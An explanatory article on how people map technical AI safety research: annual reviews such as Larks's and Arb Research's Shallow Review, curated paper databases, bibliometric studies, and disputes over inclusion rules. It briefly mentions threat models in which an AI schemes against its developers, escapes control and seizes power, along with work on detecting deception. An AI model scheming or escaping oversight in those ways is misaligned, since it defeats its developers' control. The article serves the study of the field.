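# Literature Mappings and Annual Reviews of Technical AI Safety Research

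## What is a mapping of AI safety research?

Technical AI safety is research on the design, training, testing and understanding of AI systems that aims to prevent serious harm. Some researchers work on training methods meant to give a model the goals its developers wanted. Others test finished models for dangerous abilities, or work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. They publish at machine learning conferences, on preprint servers, on company websites and on forums such as LessWrong. *How we define AI safety*, a page from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, explains that outsiders find the field hard to survey because, when the page was written, it had no authoritative journal, no category of its own in the leading research repositories, and no accepted standard for what belongs.

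Several groups have responded by listing, classifying or counting the research themselves. Any systematic attempt to do this is a mapping.

People who consult a mapping often want to know how much research addresses each way that AI could go badly wrong. A threat model describes one such way, including which systems cause the catastrophe, how they act, and which failures lead to it. In one threat model, a single very capable system pursues aims its developers never intended, escapes their control and seizes power. In another, an AI does what its users tell it to do, and they use it to make a biological weapon. In a third, many AI systems bargain and compete with each other, and their interactions cause harm even though each system behaves acceptably by itself. Research that helps with one of these threat models can be useless for the others. For example, a tool for detecting an AI's hidden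 aims would not stop a terrorist from misusing an AI that has none.

### Who makes mappings, and for whom

Mappings come in three families: annual reviews, curated databases and bibliometric studies.

Members of the AI safety community write annual reviews, which are overviews of one year's research and usually appear on a forum. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a project of the research group Arb Research, is the third in a yearly series. It arranges about 800 links in a long outline. The review is shallow because the team spent only about two hours on each entry and were not specialists in most of the topics. They wrote it partly for new researchers, who can look up existing lines of work, their standing criticisms, and whom to ask for better information.

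A curated database is a searchable collection with a record for each item. In December 2020, Riedel and Deibel released one covering research on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. They wanted donors deciding whether to fund a safety organisation to be able to see what it had produced. They aimed for near-complete coverage of formal research by safety organisations from 2016 to 2020, about 360 items, and added about 570 others less systematically. *AI Safety Papers* is a search app for the same data. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a later, much bigger database by a former quantitative trader who was new to the field. The trader had Anthropic's model Claude summarise and tag close to 4,000 papers, mainly to help researchers starting a project find relevant datasets and techniques.

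A bibliometric study applies the same test to every item in a large, predefined set of publications and reports the counts. Academics produce many of these studies, often to answer a question of their own. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined whether safety researchers and AI ethics researchers write papers together, and *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) examined whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which was supported by a small grant from BlueDot, was intended to help people decide what to work on. Policymakers are another audience. ETO is part of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose data team maintains the *Research Almanac*, an ETO website that shows research trends by country and organisation. CSET also published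 a brief on clusters of safety research, which named policymakers and engineers as the people taking an interest.

The families overlap a little. The *Research Almanac*, for example, is a standing website, like a database, but it selects papers with a classifier rather than by hand.

Unlike a mapping, a survey article explains what a body of research has found, and may not report how many papers there are or how they are distributed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a large survey that summarises the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks for governments. It covers cyberattacks and loss of control in detail, but not how many papers address either. Systematic literature reviews fall between surveys and mappings. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) used fixed search terms and explicit exclusion criteria to select 383 papers, then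 sorted all of them, so it also serves as a mapping.

Other taxonomies propose how people should divide a field. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out where more than 100 contributors from 13 countries agreed that research effort should go. It sorts the work into risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, control after deployment, and the resilience of society when prevention fails. Arb Research, by contrast, describe one chapter of their outline as "a bottom-up set of things people happen to be doing". The distinction is not strict, because the makers of mappings borrow from proposals. Silva, for example, sorts past work into 19 safety subdomains adapted from published research agendas, which were plans for future work.

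### Four choices

Anyone making a mapping has to choose a corpus (the set of documents to draw from), an inclusion rule (the test a document must pass to count as safety research), a unit to count (such as papers, organisations or whole lines of work), and a set of categories.

As a running example, suppose three researchers train a small classifier to read a language model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. The classifier flags statements by the model that its activations indicate are false. The researchers post a preprint in February 2025, and ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, accepts the paper that year. Their abstract presents the tool as a defence against scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend while appearing to comply.

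Arb Research would probably pick up the preprint. Their *Methodology* page lists the phrases they searched for on the preprint server arXiv, including "AI safety" and "AI alignment", and they also took every paper by about 120 known safety researchers. Silva would have it too, because Silva's collection covers all main-track papers from ten conferences for 2020 to 2025, including ICML 2025. Roytburg and Miller would miss it, because they excluded preprints and the 2025 ICML proceedings had not yet reached the official anthologies when they gathered their data. The former trader used snowball sampling, which means following citations outward from a starting set, and would include the deception paper if it cited at least three of roughly 350 seeds.

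Mappings also differ in their rules for including a paper. Riedel and Deibel excluded a paper if its authors would probably have written it without any concern about transformative AI. Their database stops at 2020, but the deception paper would pass this rule, given what its abstract says about scheming. ETO's analysts ask instead whether the research focuses on making AI systems do their job in real conditions with minimal side effects. Under that rule the authors' worries about the distant future hardly matter, and the paper passes again. For *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a language model assigned each paper to one class based on its title and abstract, with safety and truthfulness as separate options. If the three researchers had written about "hallucinations" and never mentioned scheming, the model could easily have put the same experiment under truthfulness.

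Every selection rule lets in some irrelevant papers and misses some relevant ones. Precision is the share of selected papers that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant papers that are selected. The early bibliometric study *AI safety* (2020) adjusted its search queries until samples suggested that 90% of the results were relevant, which measures precision but leaves recall unknown. Silva used a language model in two passes. In the first, the model kept any paper it was unsure about, which favours recall. In the second, it read the candidates more closely so that Silva could discard the weak ones.

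Mappings count the papers they include in different ways. Silva's study would count the deception paper as one paper. Arb Research counts research agendas, which are lines of work that share aims or methods and often span several papers and organisations. It would list the deception paper under the agenda "Lie and deception detectors", which already has 11 outputs, so the number of agendas would stay the same. Riedel and Deibel totalled papers by organisation because donors fund organisations.

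A mapping can also count people, usually in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full-time work. The choice of unit can reverse which research area looks larger. Arb Research put more than 500 FTEs, "in some sense", on iterative alignment, the everyday work of adjusting a model by optimising its outputs. Its outline lists 18 research outputs under the two headings with that name, but 44 under sparse coding, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into interpretable pieces. Much iterative alignment work happens in companies' post-training teams, so a count of publications probably captures little of it.

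The last part of a mapping is its categories. Silva used single-label classification, assigning each paper exactly one subdomain. The deception paper could reasonably go under interpretability, monitoring, or scheming and deception, but it will be missing from two of them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used multi-label classification, with up to three labels per paper. Arb Research let a piece of work appear in several places in their outline, but they put the category "Lie and deception detectors" in the interpretability chapter, far from the agenda for testing whether models scheme.

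### Methods and threats

The imagined paper was motivated by a threat, but a mapping would probably file it under a method, as mappings usually do. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* has 17 subdomains, and most of them name a technique or an activity: interpretability, alignment training, monitoring, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws). Only "scheming and deception" and "biorisk" plainly name a danger. Dangerous-capability evaluations and multi-agent safety arguably do too, though neither specifies the catastrophe. Arb Research's outline also consists mostly of methods. Its exceptions are mostly in the chapter on evals (tests of what a model can do or tends to do), where the headings include weapons of mass destruction, self-replication and scheming.

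Sorting by method is reasonable because abstracts nearly always state what the researchers did but often omit which harm they had in mind, if any. Silva found that 37% of safety papers frame no harm, so anyone labelling those papers by threat would be guessing.

Methods also tend to address more than one threat. Casper and Mindermann organise their main report largely by type of research, then rearrange the same priorities by policy area in a note for policymakers. Filtering a model's training data appears under biological and chemical security, child safety, and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Monitoring of AI systems in use appears under both cyber misuse and mental health. Someone counting data-filtering papers by threat would have to choose one area for each paper or count it under all of them.

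Some researchers do label papers by risk. In their 2025 review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh classified papers separately by the risks they address and the methods they offer. They found eight types of risk, most commonly "noise and outliers", meaning that a system performs badly on corrupted or unusual data. In the 2026 study they again separated risks from remedies, with 56 detailed risk categories for safety research that include jailbreaking (tricking a model past its safeguards) and sycophancy. These are technical failures. A threat model must also explain how a failure leads to a catastrophe, and the same brittle classifier could be part of several such explanations or none. The website version of Arb Research's review, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, has a second classification, by the alignment problem an agenda would help to solve, such as the difficulty of specifying human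 values. That is closer to a reason for worrying, but it is an obstacle to alignment and doesn't describe how a catastrophe would happen.

Categories that name broad dangers have a different problem, which is that they overlap. *The AI risk repository* (2024) sorts documents about AI risk into seven domains, such as misinformation and malicious use. The average document touched on 67% of the domains. Assigning each document to a single domain would have lost most of that information, though research papers may cover fewer domains than these documents, which are entirely about risk.

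Silva placed 761 papers under interpretability and 14 under scheming and deception, and took small counts like the 14 as a sign that catastrophic risks are "almost absent" from peer-reviewed safety research. The 14 are the papers for which the language model chose scheming and deception as the primary subdomain. Some of the 761 may also be attempts to catch a scheming model, like the imagined paper, but a table that counts papers only by main subject can't show how many.

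## How are the community's yearly reviews made?

The first long-running series of annual reviews advised donors. Its writer, who uses the pseudonym Larks, had worried about AI for years, and by 2016 several charities were working on the problem. People had assessed some of them individually, but Larks couldn't find anyone who had compared them, so he did it himself that December and every year until 2021. He likened the work to GiveWell's evaluations of global health charities and to a securities analyst's job of choosing between investments.

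Larks reviewed organisations rather than people or topics. He recognised that a donor who admires a piece of research could fund the researcher directly, but he thought that judging organisations keeps them accountable. He also argued that if only researchers' skill mattered, it would make little difference which organisation employed them.

### Judging a year's research against its cost

For each organisation, Larks read papers from the twelve months ending in November, wrote a short assessment of the ones that seemed most relevant, and compared the year's output with the budget. He gave extra credit, especially in the early editions, for papers that nobody outside the safety community would have written.

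Larks could not compare the organizations numerically, because nobody can observe how much a paper lowers the chance of a catastrophe. GiveWell, by contrast, can estimate how many years of life a charity saves, and an analyst can look at a company's profits. In 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that does mathematical work on how intelligent agents reason, spent about $1.75 million, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford spent about $1.4 million. Larks was more confident that FHI's work would be useful, because it dealt with the problem more directly, but he thought that almost nobody else would do MIRI's work if it stopped. He decided to give somewhat more to MIRI than to FHI, and a smaller amount to a third group with a budget of about $170,000. He published this decision in a simple letter-substitution cipher so that readers could make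 up their own minds first.

When a paper had authors at several organisations, Larks gave most of the credit to the first author's organisation. If an author belonged to both a university and a group working on existential risk, he credited the group. He admitted that this penalises organisations for working with outsiders, though a donor might want to encourage such collaboration because it expands the field.

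Larks also judged how urgently each organisation needed money by dividing its cash and pledged grants by the next year's budget to estimate how long it could keep going. In 2021 the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative had about $2.4 million and planned to spend about $2 million, so it had funds for 1.2 years. AI Safety Support, which coaches people entering the field, had enough for 0.7 years. Larks was unsympathetic to charities that wanted much more than 18 months of reserves, but he called the figures only suggestive because organisations differed in how openly they reported their finances.

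The reviews' coverage grew with the field. Larks sent his 2016 draft to six organisations before posting it, and in 2021 he sent sections to at least 22. He covered strategy and governance as well as technical work. By 2020 he was tagging each paper by topic, and the 2021 edition had 21 tags, including interpretability, value learning, game theory and policy. The tags let readers search for a topic across chapters, which he still arranged by organisation. In 2021 he also asked organisations which other organisation they most wanted to see funded. The clear winner was the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals and small projects. Larks acknowledged that the question favours well-known groups, and that some respondents might have hoped for a grant from the fund, though he doubted that this explained much.

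### What Larks could not see

Larks concentrated on papers partly because they are easier to measure than outreach or conferences, so his verdicts depended on how an organisation chose to publish. In 2017 MIRI posted much of its research on a specialist forum without writing it up as papers, and Larks treated the posts as unfinished work. He noted that counting them would make MIRI look much more productive, perhaps even accelerating, whereas on papers alone 2017 was "something of a 'down year'".

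The next year MIRI adopted a policy of keeping most results secret, and published almost nothing. Larks understood why a group might hide ideas that could help someone build dangerous AI. But an outsider could not distinguish important secret research from no research. Charlatans could exploit donors who funded secret research on trust, but refusing to fund it would reward researchers for revealing things that ought to stay secret.

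University groups caused the opposite difficulty. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and its associates published far more than Larks could cover, so he picked the papers that interested him most. He could therefore review all the work of an organisation that produced a single report, but only a sample of a prolific one's. Larks also knew that judging by track record favours established organisations over new ones. He defended this by arguing that people who know a new group personally are better placed to fund it than a stranger reading its papers.

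By 2021 the reviews were less useful for their original purpose. Larks had so many conflicts of interest, some of which he couldn't disclose, that he told readers to assume he might have one with any organisation he discussed. Much of the best research came from companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which didn't need small donors' money. Many of the good nonprofits already had enough money, and others disclosed too little for him to assess them. Larks gave to the Long-Term Future Fund that year, leaving the choice of projects to someone else.

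In August 2022, Larks (2022) announced in *Larks's Quick takes* that he would stop writing the reviews, and invited others to take over. He said that the reviews took a lot of time, that he had too many conflicts of interest, and that large donors had changed the situation for small ones. He argued that if large donors already supported a large organisation, a small gift would mostly replace some of their money. If they had turned it down, a small donor who disagreed was probably wrong. And if an organisation was too small for them to have heard of, Larks probably couldn't help either.

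Some readers thought this undersold the reviews. One replied that the reviews could now have more impact by changing the minds of large funders. Larks posted the same announcement on LessWrong, in *Larks's Shortform*, where another reader said they had never cared about the donation advice. This reader used the reviews to catch up on research and told beginners to pick a dozen interesting papers from each one. Later reviews were mostly for readers who, like this one, wanted to catch up on research.

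### From organisations to agendas

The same year, Thomas and Eli (2022) tried to explain the field in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*. Thomas wrote about 85% of the overview, mostly while attending SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and the pair spent about 75 hours on it in total.

Thomas and Eli's summary table has 24 rows. Most are still organisations or academic labs, but a few are lines of research. One row is "externalized reasoning oversight", which means having an AI reason in ordinary language so that people can check its reasoning. They estimated the size of this work as roughly one person's summer project. The same table includes DeepMind, which had 20 to 25 people on its alignment teams.

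Thomas and Eli also split organisations into projects. The Alignment Research Center had three researchers but two projects. One looked for ways to make a model report what it really believes, and the other tested whether language models could seek power successfully. Thomas and Eli explained and criticised each separately. Larks could not easily have done this by comparing an organisation's output with its budget, because the two projects shared a budget.

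The table also has a column for the problem each group was trying to solve. Some entries are close to threat models, such as deception, the risk of enormous suffering, and catastrophe caused by a lack of coordination among many powerful AI systems. Others are too vague to classify. Anthropic's entry has a question mark, and DeepMind's begins with "Many". Thomas and Eli wrote the descriptions themselves and did not ask the researchers to endorse them.

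The overview is openly opinionated. Thomas thought that most of the concern at the Center on Long-Term Risk was about a kind of suffering risk to which he gave less than a 1% chance, and he did not think its work was worth prioritising. Eli put the chance at about 5%. They expected to make mistakes and hoped readers would correct them, as some did. For example, Thomas revised the entry on the Center for AI Safety after one of its employees commented. But they knew little about academic alignment research and included only a few academics, and comments from within the community were unlikely to fill that gap.

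### The first two Shallow Reviews

In November 2023 the LessWrong users technicalities and Stag posted a "shallow review of live agendas", the first edition of the series that Arb Research now produces. They sorted research agendas under four aims: understanding existing models, controlling them, getting AI to solve the problem, and developing theory. They treated huge companies, lone researchers, and loose networks of people doing similar things alike.

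Gavin, who wrote the first-person passages, argued that nobody can improve how a field allocates its resources without knowing the current allocation. He complained that researchers had no shared knowledge of which ideas people had dropped or merely renamed. Unlike Larks's reviews, he said, the project did not mainly aim to direct donations.

An agenda qualified if Gavin had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it. He left out governance and secret research, and he did not look for academics who don't describe their work as alignment. He had planned to cover only alignment, but people told him that this would exclude most of the work, including tests of what models can do, so he broadened the review to safety.

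The entry for Timaeus, a group that studies how structure forms in a neural network during training, is typical. It begins with a one-sentence summary and a theory of change, which explains how the work is supposed to make AI safer. It also lists four researchers, an estimated effort of 10 full-time equivalents, the group's funder and resources ($145,000), and links to critiques and to outputs from 2023. Another line lists criteria from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, such as whether an organisation can keep secrets and whether it is committed to the common good. Gavin left the scores as question marks to remind readers how little people in the field know about each other.

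The theory of change is the field that comes closest to linking research to a threat, but it doesn't always come from the researchers. For iterative alignment, the everyday adjustment of models at AI companies, Gavin listed the assumptions that would have to hold for the work to be enough, and said he had not seen any of the companies state them. He thought the whole post probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims.

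The next edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), came out 13 months later. For this one, technicalities and Stag worked with Stephen McAleese, jordine and David Mathers, and they spent about an hour on each entry. This time they searched conference proceedings and arXiv for work that never appears on the community's forums, but they warned that they would still miss much academic research.

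The team dropped Yudkowsky's criteria and added new fields. One was a classification by alignment problem, drawn from a list by the researcher davidad and still used on the 2025 website. The "target case" field recorded whether the agenda was aimed at an optimistic or pessimistic version of the problem. Another recorded its broad approach, such as engineering, studying behaviour, or looking at a model's internal workings.

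The reviewers also tried to record publicly announced funding, but found it hard. The interpretability work of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, is listed at $2,642,273. The entry for capability and safety evaluations, a much larger area, has only a guess of "Tens of millions?" because companies and governments pay for a lot of it. The funding figures are therefore precise for small groups with public grants but not for the biggest spenders. Arb Research stopped collecting funding figures in 2025.

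Readers still had to point out omissions. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, a researcher included in the 2023 edition mentioned being missing from the new one, and a reply said the section had been restored. Another commenter objected to the review as a whole, arguing that its length would mislead people into thinking the field had made a lot of progress. The team disagreed, but they put a warning near the top that "activity is not the same as progress".

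### How Arb Research made the 2025 edition

The 2025 edition received funding from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also funds some of the work reviewed. The edition covers 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, with a few exceptions.

The team began with the previous year's categories and a growing collection of links. According to *Methodology*, they took all posts on the Alignment Forum and all LessWrong posts about AI, and added other people's reading lists, conference pages and a year of Twitter posts. Their arXiv search included "steerability", which some academics use instead of "alignment". They also searched for "alignment" by itself and had to discard the biology papers about aligning genetic sequences that this returned.

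Using several routes makes sense because researchers often describe the same work differently to different audiences. Larks came across an example in 2021, a paper on imitation learning by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda. In their forum post, they explained that the paper was about mesa-optimisers, which are trained systems that pursue goals of their own. The paper itself never used the term, so a keyword search for it would have found only the post.

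After collecting about 300 links by hand, the team built software to handle the rest. Language models extracted details such as titles and authors, discarded clearly irrelevant links, and suggested an agenda for each of the others. The team gave the models one simple task at a time and watched the results closely, but the models systematically missed things, so the researchers went through the filtered links themselves and reclassified them. They also tried automatic clustering and asked a model to redesign the categories to fit the papers, but neither worked well.

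*Methodology* mentions more than 2,000 raw links in one place and 3,300 candidates in another, and puts the number kept at about 700 or about 800. Whichever figures are used, the team rejected roughly three-fifths to four-fifths of what they collected.

Team members then divided up about 70 agendas, splitting and merging categories as they went. At two hours each, the agendas took about 140 hours, not counting the search. The time per output varied a lot between topics. The red-teaming heading has 57 outputs, so if its author spent the standard two hours, each output got about two minutes, which isn't enough to read much more than the abstract.

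The team searched separately for critiques, using sources such as Google Scholar citations and links between LessWrong posts. They found few technical critiques and expected that they had missed many, so an entry without critiques is only weak evidence that the agenda has no serious problems.

The team moved agendas with no public output that year to the end of the review, and put the ones they knew to be inactive in a section called the "Graveyard". In most of these cases, they first asked people involved whether the review had missed something. Ten friends in AI safety read the roughly 80-page draft, and the team then asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts closest to their expertise. The team say they wrote the text themselves, without AI, but a reader at AE Studio, an alignment company, found invented titles in the entry about the company's work.

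In 2023, Gavin matched each piece of work to a single cluster. In 2024, the team noticed that much of the most interesting research was ending up under "miscellaneous" and wondered whether a tree of headings was the wrong structure. In 2025, they kept the tree but let papers appear under more than one heading, so adding up the headings' totals can count some papers twice.

A finished entry has much the same fields as in 2024, apart from funding amounts. In Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), the agenda is to use weaker models to supervise stronger ones. The theory of change is to find techniques that do this better than current training methods, watch for when they fail as models improve, and keep the stronger systems aligned by amplifying weak oversight. The entry classes the approach as engineering, aimed at the average case, and estimates the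 effort at 2 to 20 FTEs. That range can distinguish a tiny agenda from a huge one, but it is too wide to show whether this one grew or shrank.

### Comparing one edition with another

The three editions contain about 200, 300 and 800 links, but these counts are hard to use as a measure of the field's growth over time. *Methodology* attributes the latest increase both to growth in the field and to a more thorough search, and estimates that the field is growing by around 20% a year. At that rate, 300 links in 2024 would have become about 360 in 2025. Most of the other 440 presumably come from the more thorough search, or from including things that the team would once have left out.

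The staffing estimates have a similar problem. For iterative alignment, the reviews give about 1,000 FTEs in 2023, more than 1,000 in 2024, and more than 500 in 2025. The team probably guessed differently or drew the agenda's boundary in a different place, since half of these people are very unlikely to have left in a year when the companies were expanding.

The 2025 edition also changed the categories. Earlier editions often gave an entry to a person or group, such as Timaeus, while the 2025 team tried to rely less on charismatic individuals and to sort work by type of solution. The main division is now between black-box methods, which deal with a model's behaviour from outside, and white-box methods, which look inside the model. Evaluations had grown so much that they got their own top-level section. Training data and systems of several AIs, among other topics, also have new sections, though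 the research in them isn't necessarily new.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* partly returns to covering organisations. It opens with a chapter on the large AI companies, including a table of the estimated share of staff on safety teams, the companies' legal obligations, and average safety scores from outside groups. This is a little like a Larks review, although a reader is more likely to be deciding where to work than where to donate.

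### What the team left out

Arb Research define AI safety as technical work meant to prevent future AI systems from having large *unintended* negative effects. This rules out most research on misuse, since a terrorist who uses an AI to make a weapon intends the harm. The team also left out:

- policy and strategy
- open-source intelligence, such as investigations that use public data
- society's resilience, and indirect risks from AI
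- AI rights
- tests of general capabilities
- work close to policy or commercial products, such as standards, legislation, high-security data centres and automated cybersecurity

They acknowledge that much of this is relevant to the overall risk. Their definition includes efforts to restrain AI capabilities, but they skipped most of those as well.

In practice, the review's boundary around misuse research is unclear. The outline has headings for tests of whether models know how to make biological or chemical weapons and for unlearning, which removes knowledge from a trained model. The theory of change for unlearning mentions virology and hacking, but the same techniques might also remove a model's knowledge of its own safety controls, which would help against an AI trying to escape them. The review therefore contains some research that would reduce misuse, but using it to measure how much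 misuse research exists would give a figure that is far too low.

The team relied on public information, mainly papers and blog posts, and did not try to cover private documents or chat servers. They wanted to include early ideas that are hard to explain, but say they mostly failed and captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that someone can already write a paper about. This probably makes poorly understood threats look more neglected than they are, because the review misses most of the work on any threat that researchers discuss mainly in shared drafts and private conversations.

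*Methodology* predicts that compiling the list by hand, even with help from language models, will eventually stop making sense. After the 2025 edition came out, a team member told a commenter that they were thinking of making the review real-time instead of annual. As of early December 2026, neither a real-time version nor a 2026 edition seems to have appeared, though the 2024 edition did not come out until 29 December.

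## What makes a paper count as AI safety research?

People who make mappings mainly decide whether a paper is safety research by its purpose, its topic, or the papers it cites. A paper on catching a scheming model will usually meet all three criteria. Work on adversarial robustness is harder to classify. Researchers in this area study inputs designed to make a model fail, such as a photo of a panda with faint noise added so that an image classifier labels it a gibbon. Some worry that attackers could use such inputs to get past safeguards and cause a catastrophe, while many others just want image classifiers to work. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, which calls AI safety a "fuzzy catch-all", counts defences against such inputs as safety-relevant whatever the reason for the work.

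### Asking why the authors wrote it

Riedel and Deibel included a paper in their database only if it offered something substantive on making transformative AI (TAI) safe and would probably not exist without concern about TAI. They admitted that judging motivation is subjective, but thought the alternatives were worse. Requiring papers to mention TAI would have penalised researchers who avoid the subject for the sake of appearances, while accepting everything relevant to safety would have meant including every paper on adversarial examples.

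Their other conditions were looser. Works had to be written for researchers, which ruled out popular books and articles, though Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was included because it contains a lot of research. The quality standard was about as low as a preprint server's. Blog posts had to be well known in the community because there were too many to list them all.

Riedel and Deibel then split the papers into two subjects. Technical safety covers the design and understanding of TAI systems, including alignment, verification and corrigibility (whether an AI lets people correct it or shut it down). Meta safety covers forecasting, governance, and strategy for deploying such systems. Philosophy papers could fall under either subject. Riedel and Deibel counted work on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted your choice, as technical because it bears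 on how an AI should make decisions, but counted work on how people ought to deploy TAI as meta. They generally excluded papers on the safety of self-driving cars, even though those cars can kill people today.

To find papers, Riedel and Deibel asked 17 organisations with at least a partial focus on TAI safety for lists of their output, and went through existing reviews and bibliographies. The comprehensive part of their database has about 360 items. The other 570 or so are older papers, web posts, and work from elsewhere, which they left out of their statistics because their search for them had been so patchy. Even in the comprehensive part, they found a drop in technical papers in 2020 that they couldn't explain. When a paper belonged to several organisations, they divided the credit equally.

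They classified more than 1,500 papers in total, so they must have rejected several hundred. They kept the rejected papers in the library with a "NotSafety" tag and gave borderline papers a different tag for another review.

The database came as a spreadsheet and a library for the reference manager Zotero, neither of which is pleasant to browse. Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute therefore built the AI Safety Papers app, which also includes the *Alignment Newsletter*'s summaries of many papers. A search for robustness research in the app will return only papers that Riedel and Deibel chose to include in the database.

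### Steinhardt's objection

Commenting on Riedel and Deibel's post, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt thanked them for the database but complained that it favoured large organisations. It included AugMix, a paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, but not another paper Hendrycks led the same year, on how well image classifiers handle common corruptions such as blur. The missing paper had four times as many citations and would have topped the 2019 list. The main difference Steinhardt could see was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind. He thought this kind of bias would mostly hurt junior PhD students.

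Steinhardt also named two missing papers from Zico Kolter's group, one by Eric Wong and one by Jeremy Cohen. Both were about verification, which here means proving that no small change to an input can alter a model's answer. The database already had a paper by Aditi Raghunathan, Percy Liang and Steinhardt on much the same subject.

Riedel replied that the bias was towards safety organisations, not large ones, and that small organisations were more likely to answer emails. Riedel had no easy way to track researchers outside safety organisations, and agreed that this was unfair to them. But Riedel thought the Hendrycks papers were borderline at best, because they would probably exist in a world where nobody worried about TAI. Riedel added the missing papers by Hendrycks, Wong and Cohen anyway, but guessed that they would be dropped at the next year's review.

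Steinhardt accepted the correction about organisations. He then argued that if Wong's and Cohen's papers were excluded, about half of DeepMind's should be too, because they were on almost identical topics and in some cases built directly on Wong's. He also thought the exclusion test was unreasonable. He agreed that someone else would probably have written similar papers within three years, but said that most of the papers in the database from DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI would fail the same test. He suspected that people who try to judge motivation end up relying on an organisation's brand.

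Riedel was willing to drop most of the DeepMind papers too, and agreed that judging motivation could add to the bias. But Riedel said that "motivation" meant whether a topic was unusually likely to lead to later results on TAI safety, not whether the authors were altruistic. This seems to me a different test from the published one, since a topic could be very promising for TAI safety and still attract hundreds of people who have never thought about TAI. Steinhardt saw verification in roughly this way.

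Riedel then listed four requirements for any rule and invited Steinhardt to propose a better one:

1. The rule can't depend on a paper's quality or importance, which Riedel and Deibel were unable to assess.
2. It has to include papers that are explicitly about TAI safety.
3. It can't include papers merely because they are relevant to TAI safety, since there are far too many.
4. It can't exclude papers merely because they don't mention TAI.

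Riedel could imagine dropping the requirement to include explicit papers or the requirement not to exclude papers just because they don't mention TAI. The other two requirements were essential to keep the workload manageable.

Steinhardt said that he would worry less about younger researchers if the strict test also applied to DeepMind. But the four requirements didn't settle the cases they were arguing about, and he couldn't think of a fifth that would do so without taking too much time. He guessed that if a few people at MIRI had worked on verification and most academics had ignored them, their papers would have been in the database. Verification had instead become popular in academia because early papers by Wong, Kolter, Raghunathan and others showed how to make progress, and he thought it would be strange to exclude those papers because they had succeeded. He didn't want to include every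 paper on robustness, but he thought the database should at least have the early ones that started an important line of research.

Riedel answered that the hypothetical MIRI papers shouldn't be in the database either. They might have been included because MIRI would have explained their connection to TAI, or perhaps convinced a non-expert that the connection was stronger than it was. Riedel expected that the database did contain such inconsistencies, and said the only practical remedy was to lean towards excluding all the papers concerned.

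Riedel agreed that an ideal database would include notable early work, but neither Riedel nor Deibel had the expertise to identify it. Riedel had looked at the abstracts of the verification papers and couldn't tell that they were notable. Total citation counts wouldn't help much, because the citations that mattered were from other TAI safety papers. Steinhardt had also suggested following citation trails and checking researchers' personal webpages, but Riedel and Deibel had already tried both and found too few new papers per hour. The database was a side project, and Riedel asked for experts who could judge batches of papers.

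The two agreed that the database underrepresented people outside safety organisations, and that it should treat similar papers alike. They still disagreed about which papers help to make TAI safe, and nobody had supplied the missing fifth requirement. I think Steinhardt was right about branding, because when a paper doesn't mention TAI, someone without technical training has little evidence of its relevance except where its authors work. Excluding all the disputed papers would make the database more consistent, but would also remove research that some people worried about TAI consider useful.

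### Following the citations

In 2020, two people found following citations too slow, but by 2026 a language model could do most of the reading. For *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a former trader who posts as Corm first asked Claude to find as many safety papers and existing lists of them as it could. This produced about 350 seed papers. About 8,000 papers cited at least three of them, and Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classed as AI safety. The database had grown to nearly 4,000 entries by the time Corm announced it.

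The database uses citations to find candidate papers, and Claude then selects among them by content, because a paper can cite three safety papers in its introduction and still be about something else. Claude's classification removed about five-eighths of the papers that had passed the citation test.

Corm warned that the result is biased towards the seeds. Suppose the seeds include forty papers on interpretability and only two on systems of many AIs. A new interpretability paper will easily cite three of the forty. Even if a new paper on many-AI systems cites both relevant seeds, it will miss the threshold and Claude will never classify it, unless it also cites a seed on another topic. A topic that the first search missed could therefore look tiny in the final database even if hundreds of people worked on it.

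The method also favours recent papers, since a paper from 2020 can't cite a seed from 2023. Corm expected to have missed some work from 2020 and 2021 for this reason. Blog posts and anything else without an arXiv version are underrepresented too. The database had nothing from *Distill*, an online journal that published influential interpretability research, when Corm announced it.

One way to check how much a collection depends on its seeds is to remove some and see how much of it the search can still reach. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) describes such a simulation for a much smaller collection, which grew from 18 seeds to 143 entries. With any single seed removed, the search could still reach more than 95% of the collection, which is good evidence that no one seed was essential. But the simulation used only papers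 that the search had already found, so it doesn't show what a different set of 18 seeds would have turned up.

Small snowball samples need just as much filtering. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) found 576 papers that cited at least one of four seeds, and kept 94. It excluded papers that used the term "value alignment" only in passing, and also limited the number because annotation took so long.

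Roytburg and Miller had a further reason to avoid this method. They were studying how researchers are connected, so finding papers by following connections would have influenced their results.

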